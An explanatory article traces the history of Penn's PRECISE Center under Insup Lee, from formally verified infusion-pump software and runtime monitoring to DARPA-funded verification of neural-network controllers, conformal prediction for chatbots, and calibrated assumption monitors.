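# Insup Lee's PRECISE Center at Penn and its turn to learning-enabled systems

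## What was the PRECISE Center built to do?

The PRECISE Center at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) studies computers that control physical machines such as pacemakers, infusion pumps, cars and aircraft. Its name stands for Penn Research in Embedded Computing and Integrated Systems Engineering. Insup Lee, a computer scientist at Penn since 1983, co-founded the center in 2008 and became its director. Penn Engineering's directory page *Insup Lee* lists him as director.

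For its first decade, the center worked mostly on software that engineers write by hand to a specification and then try to prove safe. From about 2018, much of its work turned to machines that use a neural network for part of their perception or control. The change is of interest because the center specializes in evidence that might persuade a regulator to allow a device to be used on patients, and neural networks lack some of what that evidence used to depend on.

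### A pump that has to stop in time

After surgery, many patients get opioids from a pump with a button they can press to request an extra dose, called a bolus. Too much of the drug can stop a patient's breathing, so the pump limits the number of doses. Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that a patient can still get too much if a nurse misprograms the pump, someone loads the wrong concentration, or a person other than the patient presses the button. As a remedy, they describe an interlock in which a pulse oximeter measures heart rate and blood oxygen, and a controller uses the measurements to stop the pump if the patient's condition is becoming dangerous.

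The computer inside the pump is an embedded system, meaning one built into a device to control it. It is also a real-time system, so a correct stop command that misses its deadline is a failure. The pump, oximeter, controller, network and patient together form a cyber-physical system, in which computers and networks sense and control a physical process, in this case the patient's body.

The deadline comes from two regions in the space of possible readings. In the alarming region a clinician would worry; in the critical region the patient is in imminent danger. The controller orders a stop when the patient enters the alarming region, and the motor must halt before the patient reaches the critical one. In between, the oximeter has to take a reading, the network has to carry it, the controller has to decide, the network has to carry the command, and the motor has to stop. The design is safe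 if

$$t_{reading} + t_{network} + t_{decision} + t_{command} + t_{motor} < t_{crit}$$

where $t_{crit}$ is the shortest time in which any patient covered by the model can cross from the edge of one region to the edge of the other.

Finding $t_{crit}$ requires a model of the patient. The drug level in the blood changes continuously, following differential equations, while the pump jumps between discrete modes such as infusing and stopped. A model that combines both kinds of change is a hybrid system. Since patients differ, the researchers gave the model's parameters ranges instead of fixed values and took the worst case over all combinations. This is a small instance of reachability analysis, which means computing a set that contains every state a system can reach and checking that none is unsafe. Once they had $t_{crit}$, they could leave out the patient model and check only the timing,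 using a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a simplified model. mLAB, a Penn laboratory that worked on the interlock, regards this link between the detailed and simplified models as the main contribution because it keeps the simplified check conservative.

All of that happens at design time, before the device reaches a patient. Runtime monitoring checks for failing requirements or assumptions while the system operates. For example, if a proof assumes a two-second network delay, its guarantee may not hold when the delay is ten seconds. A monitor on the interlock could time the oximeter's messages and stop the pump when one arrives later than the proof allowed for.

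Lee and colleagues openly simplified the problem. They assumed a linear relation between drug concentration and vital signs, and they left the exact borders of the two regions to others. Blood oxygen may also fall only after the patient has been harmed. A sensor for exhaled carbon dioxide would detect the problem much sooner, but it is more expensive and more invasive. Even without machine learning, the pump had what engineers call a sim-to-real gap, a difference between how a system behaves in its model and in the world. Unlike some other devices, the pump can be stopped safely, at least for a while. An insulin pump has no such safe default, since high blood sugar is harmful too.

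### Grants, a modeling language and a way to watch programs

Lee's group was working on such problems well before 2008. In 2000 the student newspaper The Daily Pennsylvanian reported a $2.2 million grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for software in systems that mix discrete and continuous behavior. Lee led the project, with Rajeev Alur, Vijay Kumar, George Pappas and Oleg Sokolsky. Lee told the paper that the problem was difficult because computer science studied discrete systems and control theory studied continuous ones, while an autopilot is both. In January 2002 The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn computer scientists get research grant* reported a three-year, $2.84 million Defense Department grant to Penn and several other colleges to make embedded systems more dependable. Lockheed Martin, Allied Signal and Boeing had shown interest in the research.

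DARPA also supported CHARON, a language for describing hybrid systems. Alur, Grosu and colleagues proposed it in 2000 in *Modular Specification of Hybrid Systems in Charon*. CHARON describes a system using agents and modes. Agents are parts of the system that run side by side; in the pump example, the patient, the controller and the pump would each be an agent. A mode describes what an agent does at a given time, so the pump agent would have modes for infusing, paused and alarming. Modes can contain further modes. This division is meant to make proofs reusable. In *Hierarchical Hybrid Modeling of Embedded Systems*, Alur, Dang and colleagues gave the language a theory of refinement that works part by part. Roughly, an engineer can replace a coarse model of one component with a more detailed one that refines it, and what held for the whole system still holds. Their examples came from cars coordinating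 on automated highways. Penn Engineering's *The PRECISE Center Turns 15* (2023) lists CHARON among the center's notable systems, although the language is eight years older than the center. The same list includes Verisig, a tool for checking neural-network controllers.

Lee's other line of work started from a weakness in formal proof: a proof usually concerns a design, not the program someone later writes from it. *A Monitoring and Checking Framework for Run-time Correctness Assurance*, by Lee, Ben-Abdallah and colleagues, proposed watching the program itself as it runs. *Java-MaC* (2004) describes a prototype that extracts events from a running Java program and compares them with a formal statement of the requirements. The method checks the real program, but only in the execution it observes, which is far less than a proof covers. Fifteen years later, the field's main conference gave Lee's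 work on monitoring its Test-of-Time Award, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Short Biography*.

### The founding, and ninety-seven requirements for a pump

In *Welcome to PRECISE!*, Lee dates the center to September 2008 and says its purpose was to bring electrical and systems engineers together with computer scientists to study how machines interact with the physical world through their computers. The grants of the previous decade support his account, since their teams already included both groups.

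An undated brochure from the PRECISE Center lists its research areas: medical devices, cars, energy-efficient buildings, wireless control of factories and refineries, formal verification, and "safe autonomy". The autonomy entry looks like a later addition because it mentions recent fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles. Other records support the rest of the list. CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, lists buildings, cars, medical devices and industrial wireless networks as interests of Rahul Mangharam, a founding member. In October 2013 the center reported a lecture by Mangharam on scheduling energy systems so that their demand does not peak at the same time, and its 2014 news includes work on testing medical-device software and a gift from Toyota for automotive systems. The center used formal verification throughout its medical work, which included its best-documented early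 project, the pain pump.

*Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (Lee, 2011) cites about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, and 87 recalls, with software defects among the most common types of problem. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasoned that inspecting a company's development process gives only indirect knowledge of the software, and that only the simplest systems can be tested comprehensively. It therefore began a project to publish models and safety specifications that manufacturers could adapt, and it names Penn as a collaborator. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) presented work from this collaboration in June 2007, before the center existed.

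Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, then tried to build a working pump from the FDA's documents. They translated the FDA's model by hand into a network of timed automata (state machines with clocks) that had more than 50 states and 100 transitions. The FDA's model included timeouts but not their lengths, so the team chose values based on limits in the safety requirements. Next they turned requirements into logical formulas so that a model checker could search for violations. For example, "No bolus dose shall be possible during the power-on self-test" became a statement that no reachable state combines a self-test in progress with a bolus request.

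It found none, for the requirements that reached it. Most did not:

| What the team could do with the requirement | Number (of 97) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write it as a formula and verify it on the model | 20 | The pump gives an alert if it stays paused for more than t minutes |
| Write it as a formula, but the model lacked the detail to check it | 23 | After a fault the pump stops at once, without finishing its stroke |
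| Check it only on the finished pump | 31 | A caregiver can program the flow rate of a bolus |
| None of these, because it was vague or concerned the pump's surroundings | 23 | Breaks in the flow at low rates should be "minimal" |

Even a verified formula could cover less than the English requirement it represented. One requirement forbids normal bolus doses whenever a pump alarm is active, but its formula covers only the alarm for an unknown drug. Another limits the self-test to t seconds. The model had no details of the self-test, so the team instead checked that the pump raises an alarm if the test exceeds that limit.

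A second tool generated C code from the verified model. The tool was designed for systems with no external environment, so the researchers wrote the connections to the buttons, clock and hardware themselves. They judged separating the system from its environment to be the most error-prone part of the method. They used a secondhand pump and controlled its motor and buzzer with their own processors. They then ran the pump and the model through the same scenarios, and the code worked on the real pump. In one scenario, they paused an infusion, waited past the time limit and confirmed that the alarm state followed.

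Lee and colleagues also describe an assurance case for this pump, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The FDA had begun asking pump makers for such arguments in draft guidance in 2010. An assurance case can also cover the 77 requirements that were not model-checked, because test results and design reviews, as well as proofs, can support its claims, though someone must still judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

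Any intelligence in the center's medical systems came from rules that people had written. For patients recovering from heart bypass surgery, Lee and colleagues describe a "smart alarm" that combined several vital signs in a table based on how clinicians reason. They later applied it to 751 minutes of records from nine patients, a very small sample. It was active for 55 percent as long as the standard alarms and covered nine of the ten occasions on which staff intervened. Lee and colleagues considered it an advantage that the table needed no large body of past data. Lee's biography in *Security and Privacy-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, from the same years, lists formal methods, runtime verification and assurance cases among his interests and does not mention machine learning.

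### Software that changes after the tests

One early collaborator brought the group adaptive software, whose behavior could change in flight. Matthew Clark, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says in the center's brochure that he first worked with Penn's researchers in 2005, on a small-business grant for validating safety-critical flight control at run time. He credits Penn's tools with helping to guarantee the software's safety, but his testimonial gives no results.

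The technical thinking is easier to follow in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), a report that Lee, Pappas and Sokolsky co-wrote eight years later. In the introduction, Clark argues that certification required engineers to verify every possible state before a system flew, which is impossible for adaptive software with a nearly infinite number of states. The alternative was to leave the advanced controller unverified and pair it with a verified fallback. Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin had already developed this approach, called runtime assurance, for flight control, and Carnegie Mellon University had a similar design called Simplex.

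The hard part is knowing when to switch. Let $X_B$ be the set of states from which the simple baseline controller can still bring the aircraft to safety, and let $T$ be the time a switch takes. From the current state $x$, the advanced controller could take the aircraft to any state in a set $X_A(x,T)$ before the switch is complete. The advanced controller may stay in charge as long as

$$X_A(x,T) \subset X_B$$

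and no monitor has found a fault in it. The pump interlock follows the same logic, with "stop the motor" as its baseline controller.

Lee and Sokolsky wrote the part on monitors, which divides the job into observing the system, checking the observations and recovering from a violation. Each step can interfere with the others. Observation uses processor time and may delay the switch between controllers. With too little observation, a violation goes undetected, and a false alarm removes a controller that was working well.

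To apply the rule, an engineer needs models of the aircraft, the baseline controller, the computers' timing and the sensor noise. The engineer also needs a model of the advanced controller, or of a simplified version of it, and a definition of its correct behavior. These two are hard to supply when the controller is adaptive software, and harder when it is a neural network. Engineers call such a part a learning-enabled component because its behavior comes from data, and they call a cyber-physical system that contains one a learning-enabled system.

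*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides for a DARPA program on autonomy, uses the example of a network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft has strayed from the center line of a taxiway. Engineers train a network for this task because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a center line. Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, points out that under the aviation software standard, developers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else, but that nothing in a network's code traces back to a requirement.

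Modeling is also harder. The network is a mathematical function that anyone with the file can evaluate, but there is no model of the images that describes how the taxiway looks from every position, in every light, with every patch of wear. Clark and colleagues report that four dimensions were a challenge for one reachability toolbox, and a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has ten thousand values. The two figures count different things (system states and component inputs), but an analysis of the whole loop has to deal with both.

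Cofer demonstrated the problem with a network that was deliberately trained poorly, on morning images only. It then had to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon, when its inputs were out-of-distribution, meaning different from its training images. The remedy was runtime assurance, and the slides cite the 2013 study. Monitors estimated the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, and slowed or halted the aircraft when it was likely to stray.

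The extra sensors were there because the switching rule starts from the current state $x$, and if $x$ comes only from the network being checked, the rule inherits the network's mistakes. A taxiing aircraft has other sources for $x$. Cofer's slides leave open whether engineers can in general build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself.

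## When and why did the center take up machine learning?

In August 2017 DARPA briefed researchers on Assured Autonomy, a new program about machines whose behavior comes partly from data. In *Assured Autonomy* (2017), Sandeep Neema, the program's manager, compared two cars with electronic brakes. In one, a driver presses the pedal and software passes the command on, and engineers know how to argue that this is safe. In the other, a neural network processes camera images of the road and the car brakes by itself to avoid a collision. Neema wrote that nobody could provide safety assurance for the second car. More testing would not solve the problem, because it would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion, according to a RAND Corporation estimate that Neema cited.

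Lee led a project at Penn under this program. The "18" in its contract number stands for fiscal year 2018, and DARPA scheduled the teams to start in May 2018. The center's turn to machine learning is easiest to date from this contract.

### Proofs that hold under conditions

DARPA's central idea was continual assurance. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) defines it as assurance that engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate while the system operates. An ordinary assurance case is complete before the device goes into use. Neema wanted one that could change during operation, because some of its evidence would be conditional. For example, engineers might prove that a car stays in its lane as long as the network's estimate of the lane's position is never off by more than 30 centimeters. The proof applies only while that condition holds,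 so the car needs a way to detect when it doesn't.

The briefing included targets, which Neema offered as illustrations and not as fixed requirements:

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design-time analysis can handle | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 | 100 dimensions, 4–6 |
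| Extra computing load from monitoring | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

Penn's plan again divided the work between design time and run time. The project's web page, *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes analysis that proves a vehicle safe under stated assumptions about its surroundings, and monitoring that checks whether those assumptions still hold. The pain pump had also needed both. The new difficulty was that some assumptions concerned data, such as whether the images a car encounters on the road resemble the ones its network was trained on.

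The research covered proofs about neural-network controllers, measures of a classifier's confidence, detection of shifts in the data, and assurance cases that incorporate evidence during operation. It also covered training controllers from formal specifications and planning missions in unmapped places.

According to Penn's page, the project began because researchers had put learning into driverless cars without understanding when and how it works, and fatal accidents followed. This is a plausible motive, but the funding mattered too. DARPA used terms such as "learning-enabled component" and "dynamic assurance" in its briefing before Penn's project began, and the project adopted them. Lee's group already had the hybrid-system models, monitors and assurance cases that DARPA wanted. An undated PRECISE Center advertisement, *Postoctoral positions in learning-enabled CPS at University of Pennsylvania*,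 suggests that the group had less experience with learning. The center sought people in machine learning, adversarial learning, formal methods, control and assurance cases, preferably with knowledge of more than one of these fields.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the program's first 18 months. Penn and Vanderbilt University worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that had to inspect structures on the seafloor without a map of the area. DARPA says learning greatly reduced the time and energy the mission required, but gives no figures. It also describes Vanderbilt's software without saying which parts came from Penn. Neema said the program's technologies still needed important work before anyone could deploy them.

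### A course and a Center for Safe AI

Lee began teaching the subject while the DARPA project was in its first phase. In the opening slides for *CIS 700/002*, dated 22 January 2019, Lee (2019) called safe autonomy "an emerging area with significant challenges". The topics included verification of learned components, but most of the others came from the center's existing work, including hybrid systems, testing, runtime verification and the gap between design time and run time. Lee was applying the center's existing methods to learned components. According to the course page, *CIS 700-002* (University of Pennsylvania, 2019), the course would also cover new algorithms for autonomy that would be easier to assure. Justin Gottschlich of Intel Labs lectured on detecting anomalies, and students could build a detector for Intel's data or devise attacks on a simulated self-driving car.

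The same course helps to date another initiative, the PRECISE Center for Safe AI. On the initiative's undated web page, the PRECISE Center announces the course as new "this Spring", so that passage must come from about the start of 2019. The Center for Safe AI therefore existed by about spring 2019. Someone edited the page later, because it also lists a Defense Department grant that Penn won only in 2020. The page does not show when the Center for Safe AI opened or which of its 25 listed projects were there at the start. Some of those projects, such as removing unneeded code from software to make it more secure, have little to do with machine learning, so the name seems to have covered older work as well as new.

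The page's argument for the initiative is that 99 percent reliability may be enough for many uses of AI but is too low where a life depends on the system. It does not say what the 99 percent is a percentage of. If it means individual decisions, simple arithmetic supports the argument. Take a controller that makes ten decisions a second, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and assume the errors are independent. The chance of getting through seven seconds without an error is

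$$0.99^{70} \approx 0.49$$

or slightly worse than a coin toss. Over a minute it falls to about 0.2 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of an error-free hour, the controller could make only about one error in 3.6 million decisions.

Real errors are rarely independent, though. Ten camera images from the same second look nearly alike, and a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. This makes long error-free stretches more common than calculated, but it also makes the errors more dangerous. One percent of an hour is 36 seconds. Isolated errors might barely affect a controller that averages its readings over a second, but if the errors come all at once, a car at highway speed travels about a kilometer while its network misreads the road.

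The calculation also treats every error as equally serious. Misreading a sign does no harm when the car is parked, and a good fallback can prevent many mistakes on the road from causing harm. The error rate of the network alone is therefore a poor measure of how often the whole system hurts someone. This is a better argument for the center's approach than the 99 percent figure, because its researchers analyze the network together with the machine it controls.

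### Learning that withstands attack

Up to this point, the center had mainly offered to check what others had trained. The Safe AI page says that its researchers make existing AI designs safer. In October 2020 Penn announced a grant with a more ambitious purpose. Lerner (2020), in *Penn Engineering and CHOP Researchers Receive $6 Million Grant to Make AI*, describes a five-year Defense Department award, led by Lee, for machine learning that withstands attacks. An attacker could subtly alter a speed-limit sign so that a self-driving car's network fails to recognize it, without breaking into the car's software. The kind of monitor Lee had built for Java programs might find nothing wrong, because the code would still be running as its programmers intended.

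The team took young children as its model. In the abstract of their proposal, *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Bastani and colleagues contrast a network that takes in millions of labeled pictures with a child who forms ideas about the world, tests them, and quickly decides whom to trust. The researchers hoped that a system that learned concepts such as shapes, and built new concepts on old ones, would be harder to fool. They acknowledged that a change in the surroundings that spoils an old concept may also spoil the new ones that depend on it.

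The proposal counted dust on a lens and the change from day to night as adversarial inputs, along with deliberate tampering. Such problems could enter through the training data or during operation. The proposal therefore had three parts: learning robust concepts, adapting to change, and verifying and monitoring what the system had learned. The third part continued the DARPA plan, with proof before deployment and monitoring afterward.

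Lee and colleagues wrote in the proposal that learning systems could "revolutionize the battlefield", and they planned to use a robot in their tests as a stand-in for future military machines. The version of the abstract on the center's website, *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks (ARO MURI)*, changes "intelligent battlefield services" to "intelligent services" and omits the sentences about military use, but keeps the same technical aims.

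### Language models arrive

By the center's fifteenth anniversary in August 2023, ChatGPT had changed what most people meant by AI. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering, told Penn Engineering that large language models were "the rage", while PRECISE was working on AI with safety guarantees for safety-critical systems such as medical devices. In the same article, Lee spoke of the "inevitable and autonomous evolution of artificial cognition" and called for work with outside experts and affected communities. His remarks are too general to show a technical position on language models.

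The dean's contrast was already out of date. Four weeks earlier, the PRECISE Center (2023) had reported that Lee and three co-authors had won a best-paper award at a machine-learning workshop for TRAC ("Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Chatbot"). The later version of the method, *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023), works on a system that looks up passages in a source such as Wikipedia and has a language model answer from them. Such a system can find the wrong passage or misuse the right one.

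TRAQ returns a set of answers instead of one, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Each candidate $y$ for a question $x$ gets a score $s(x,y)$, which is low if the two fit well, and the set contains every candidate below a cutoff:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \tau\,\}$$

The researchers set the cutoff $\tau$ using questions whose answers they already know. With 300 such questions and an allowed error of 5 percent, $\tau$ is the 286th smallest score among the correct answers. The set then includes a correct answer to a new question of the same kind at least 95 percent of the time.

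Li and colleagues apply this once to the passages and once to the answers. The chance that either step fails is at most the sum of the two error rates, so rates of 4 percent for passages and 6 percent for answers guarantee that both steps succeed at least 90 percent of the time. To score an answer, they have the model respond 30 times for each passage, group the responses that mean the same thing, and treat meanings that recur more often as more certain.

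The guarantee rests on three assumptions: new questions resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, the search returns the right passage, and a correct answer appears among the model's 30 attempts. In tests with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the sets contained a correct answer as often as guaranteed, and they were 16.2 percent smaller on average than those of a simpler version of the method. But the researchers tested only questions that met the last two assumptions, which excluded those the system could not answer. They also counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped fairly modestly with the reference answer's. The highest level they tested was 90 percent. That may be acceptable for a system that answers trivia, but one of the four test sets was biomedical, and the center considers even 99 percent too low for life-critical systems.

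The center also studied language models as tools for its older field. *Testing learning-enabled cyber-physical systems with Large-Language Models* (Zheng, Mok and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Lee and Sokolsky, examines their use in testing machines that contain learned components. Lee spoke more broadly in *PRECISE Industry Advisory Board*, an undated Penn Engineering announcement that is probably from 2024. Lee said that developing software with AI is "fundamentally different from the way we did before" and that "every aspect of computing has changed". Lee gave this as a reason for closer ties with industry but did not say what it means for proving software safe.

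### What would a safe chatbot be?

TRAQ deals with whether answers are correct and avoids the hard question of whether they are harmful. A chatbot can give a correct answer that is harmful, or a wrong one that does not matter. In February 2025, researchers discussed this problem at a Penn workshop that Alur organized and Lee attended. ASSET, a separate Penn center for trustworthy AI, hosted it. The National Science Foundation arranged the meeting for grant holders, most of whom came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) summarizes their discussions with researchers from machine learning and language processing.

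An engineer can often describe a vehicle's safety as a set of permitted states. For example, a small drone must not hit the ceiling, and a car must not exceed the speed limit. Position and speed are numbers, so a program can check the rule and an analysis can try to prove that the vehicle never breaks it. A chatbot has no comparable set of permitted sentences, because whether an explanation of a drug's dose is safe depends on who is asking and what they intend to do with it. If a robot spills water, one can measure the spill, but the participants agreed that context matters there too, because a spill in a laboratory is less serious than one in the home of someone who needs assistance.

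The workshop report describes two further problems that make chatbots hard for a center like PRECISE. Formal verification often cannot handle properties that concern meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. Runtime monitoring lacks ground truth, a known correct answer to compare with. Cofer's taxiing aircraft could check its network against satellite navigation, but a chatbot answering an open question usually has no such independent reference.

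Vehicles are the easier case. The participants also wanted clearer definitions of safety for autonomous driving and medical devices, and worried that guarding against every worst case might make a system so cautious that it became less safe. Some of the FDA's pump requirements had also been vague.

### Agents for unfamiliar places

Some of the center's newer work aims to make AI more capable, such as REGENT, an agent that plays games and controls simulated robots it did not encounter in training. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Lee, begins with a very simple baseline. Given a few expert demonstrations in a new environment, the baseline finds the recorded situation most like the current one and copies what the expert did. Although it has no trained policy, it matched or beat the leading general agents of the time.

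REGENT combines copying with a neural network that also sees the retrieved examples:

$$\pi = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{copy} + \left(1-e^{-10d}\right)\pi_{network}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's choice of action and $d$ is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the present situation and the closest recorded one. If the two situations are identical, the agent copies the recorded action. Copying has a weight of 37 percent at a distance of 0.1 and less than 1 percent at 0.5. Sridhar and colleagues trained one version on 145 environments. In environments it had not seen, it did better than JAT, a larger agent trained on five to ten times as much data, even when JAT received extra training on the new environment.

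REGENT adapts to new settings without changing its network, which the PRECISE Center (2025) describes as "zero training," but the agent still needs an expert's demonstrations from each new setting. REGENT addresses a weakness that worried the DARPA teams, since learned components often fail in unfamiliar conditions. It also gives a verifier more to check, because the agent's behavior depends on demonstrations supplied after training.

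The center also reported work on models that combine video, sound and text. In its example, a patient denies drinking while a spouse silently signals disagreement, and a model that relies on the words alone misses the contradiction. Jean Park, a doctoral student, presented a score for how much each type of input contributes to answering a question about a video. The score showed that models can do well on existing test sets without combining their inputs, so a high mark on such a test is weak evidence that a model would notice this kind of contradiction.

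The 2020 grant has ended. The University of Pennsylvania's *Project Overview & Accomplishments* lists TRAQ, REGENT and safeguards for multilingual language models among its results, along with tools for verifying controllers. TRAQ has no obvious connection to how children learn, so the project evidently widened as the field changed. Lee's description of the center's main concern has changed less. In a biography for a recent industry event, the PRECISE Center adds adversarial learning to Lee's fields of expertise and says the work has expanded to safe autonomy. But it still gives the focus as life-critical embedded systems and does not mention language models.

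## How does the center try to assure a learned component?

The center could use reachability analysis of hybrid systems for the design-time proofs in its DARPA plan. But reachability tools work on modes and differential equations, which a neural network doesn't have.

### Rewriting a network as a hybrid system

Earlier tools could check a neural network in isolation, for example by proving that inputs within certain limits never push its output above a given value. But they relied on the network's response consisting of straight-line pieces, and in general they could not follow a car or drone whose motion obeys nonlinear equations, so they could not prove that the network and machine together stay safe. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by turning the network itself into a hybrid system.

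A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, using weights fixed in training, and passes the sum $x$ through a function. Verisig handles networks that use a smooth function such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Ivanov and colleagues added an artificial time $t$:

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-xt}}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = x\,g\,(1-g)$$

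At $t=0$, $g$ is 0.5 for any input, and at $t=1$ it equals the neuron's output. For $x=2$, it starts at 0.5, climbs quickly, then flattens and reaches 0.88. A reachability tool can follow this curve just as it follows the path of a car. Given only that $x$ lies between 1 and 2, the tool computes a range that contains every output from 0.73 to 0.88.

The whole network becomes a hybrid system with one mode per layer plus a starting mode. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next layer and resets. A network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons needs $L+1$ modes and $2N$ continuous states, half for the neurons' values and half for the sums that feed them. The layers reuse the same states, so a deeper network adds modes but no states. Ivanov and colleagues combined this system with a model of the machine and ran an existing reachability tool on the result.

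One test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a controller by trial and error. An underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A controller normally passes if it averages a score of 90 over 100 trials, but Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that theirs would score at least 90 from every starting position. They divided the positions into 13 intervals and completed the proof for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. In the remaining interval they found a start from which the car scored only 88, a failure that a good average could hide. In the other test, they proved that a modeled quadrotor would stay within 0.32 meters of its planned path and so avoid the obstacles.

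They also compared Verisig with an optimization-based method on networks of two to ten layers, without any machine attached. The optimization method was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

### A proof meets a shiny wall

In both tests the network received the machine's position and velocity directly. Most machines have to work these out from sensors, so the group moved on to a small racing car that steers with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained a dozen networks to steer the car around a right-angle turn in a hallway. They tried to prove that, from any starting position in a 20-centimeter range, the car would stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls for seven seconds.

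A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays. Verisig could handle about 40, and even then its analysis of two of the 100 pieces of the starting range did not finish within 24 hours. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and most of the rest went to the model of the car and its lidar. Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately. If a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a tiny uncertainty in the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty in distance.

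The researchers then ran each of the dozen 21-ray networks on the real car, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times without. Here a run was safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the proof. Grouping their results by how the proof went gives this picture:

| Outcome of the proof | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
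|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with the starting range in 0.5 cm pieces | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not proved | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All | 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Two networks with a completed proof crashed in 18 of 20 runs. The proofs were valid for every reading that the lidar model could produce, and in that model each ray returns the distance to the wall it hits. On a shiny surface the ray bounces away and the car receives a reading as if the way were clear, so the network steers on inputs outside the proof. Some rays failed even when the surfaces were covered, which caused the crashes in those runs too. The researchers produced similar crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, but they could not train a network that withstood the fault.

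Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behavior in the covered hallway. The table gives little support for this conclusion, because the networks without a proof did about as well there. The difficulty of the proof may be more informative. A network whose proof needs smaller pieces is probably more sensitive to small changes in its input, and the two networks that needed them were among the worst in the uncovered hallway. However, all five networks in the top row came from the same training algorithm, as did a network without a proof that was safe in nine of ten uncovered runs. The training method could also explain the difference.

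Proofs have since become much faster. Reachability tools enclose a set of states in a slightly larger one that is easier to compute with, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. In 2021, *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, reduced this excess by rotating the sets to fit more tightly. For one 0.5-centimeter piece of the racing-car problem, the time fell from more than 14 hours to 57 minutes. A single processor core took only 61 minutes, so almost all of the gain came from the mathematics. The test still used 21 rays. *POLAR-Express* (2023) reported tighter results and faster verification than six other tools.

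*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that can now handle image-processing networks and other networks large enough for real control and perception tasks. Many of these results cover only the network, for a stated set of inputs, and someone still has to relate them to the machine. A faster tool would not have prevented the hallway crashes either, because the model did not account for the missing rays.

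### One probability from two monitors

The car could not detect that an assumption of its proof had failed. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposed a separate monitor for each assumption, since a single monitor for all of them would be hard to build. Each monitor outputs a probability that its assumption holds. The researchers calibrate the monitors on past data, so that when a monitor outputs 0.8, its assumption should hold about 80 percent of the time.

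Suppose a proof needs the vehicle to be in a state that the proof covers and to respond to commands as its model predicts. If the monitors give 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest rule multiplies them:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

This is correct if the two assumptions fail independently. If they never fail together, the true probability is 0.70, and if the first fails only when the second does, it is 0.80. Assuming independence makes little difference here. But when both monitors give 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the rule is least reliable when the monitors' outputs are near 0.5. The theorems of Ruchkin and colleagues require the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known, which they report was approximately true in their experiments.

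They tested the method in simulation on Mountain Car and on an underwater vehicle from the DARPA program. Mountain Car had noisy sensors and, in some runs, a steeper hill than the proof covered. The underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline while staying 10 to 50 meters from it. In a third of its runs, a fin could jam and limit how sharply the vehicle could turn.

For the car, the product differed from the observed frequency of safe outcomes by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for the better single monitor. For the underwater vehicle, both figures were about 11 points, so combining the monitors barely improved calibration. In its worst confidence band, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points for both vehicles. Ruchkin and colleagues then tuned the monitors to be more cautious. This removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but raised its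 average error to 31 points, and it hardly helped for the car. Errors this large are far too large for a life-critical device. They suggest using such a monitor as an early warning instead of the final check on safety.

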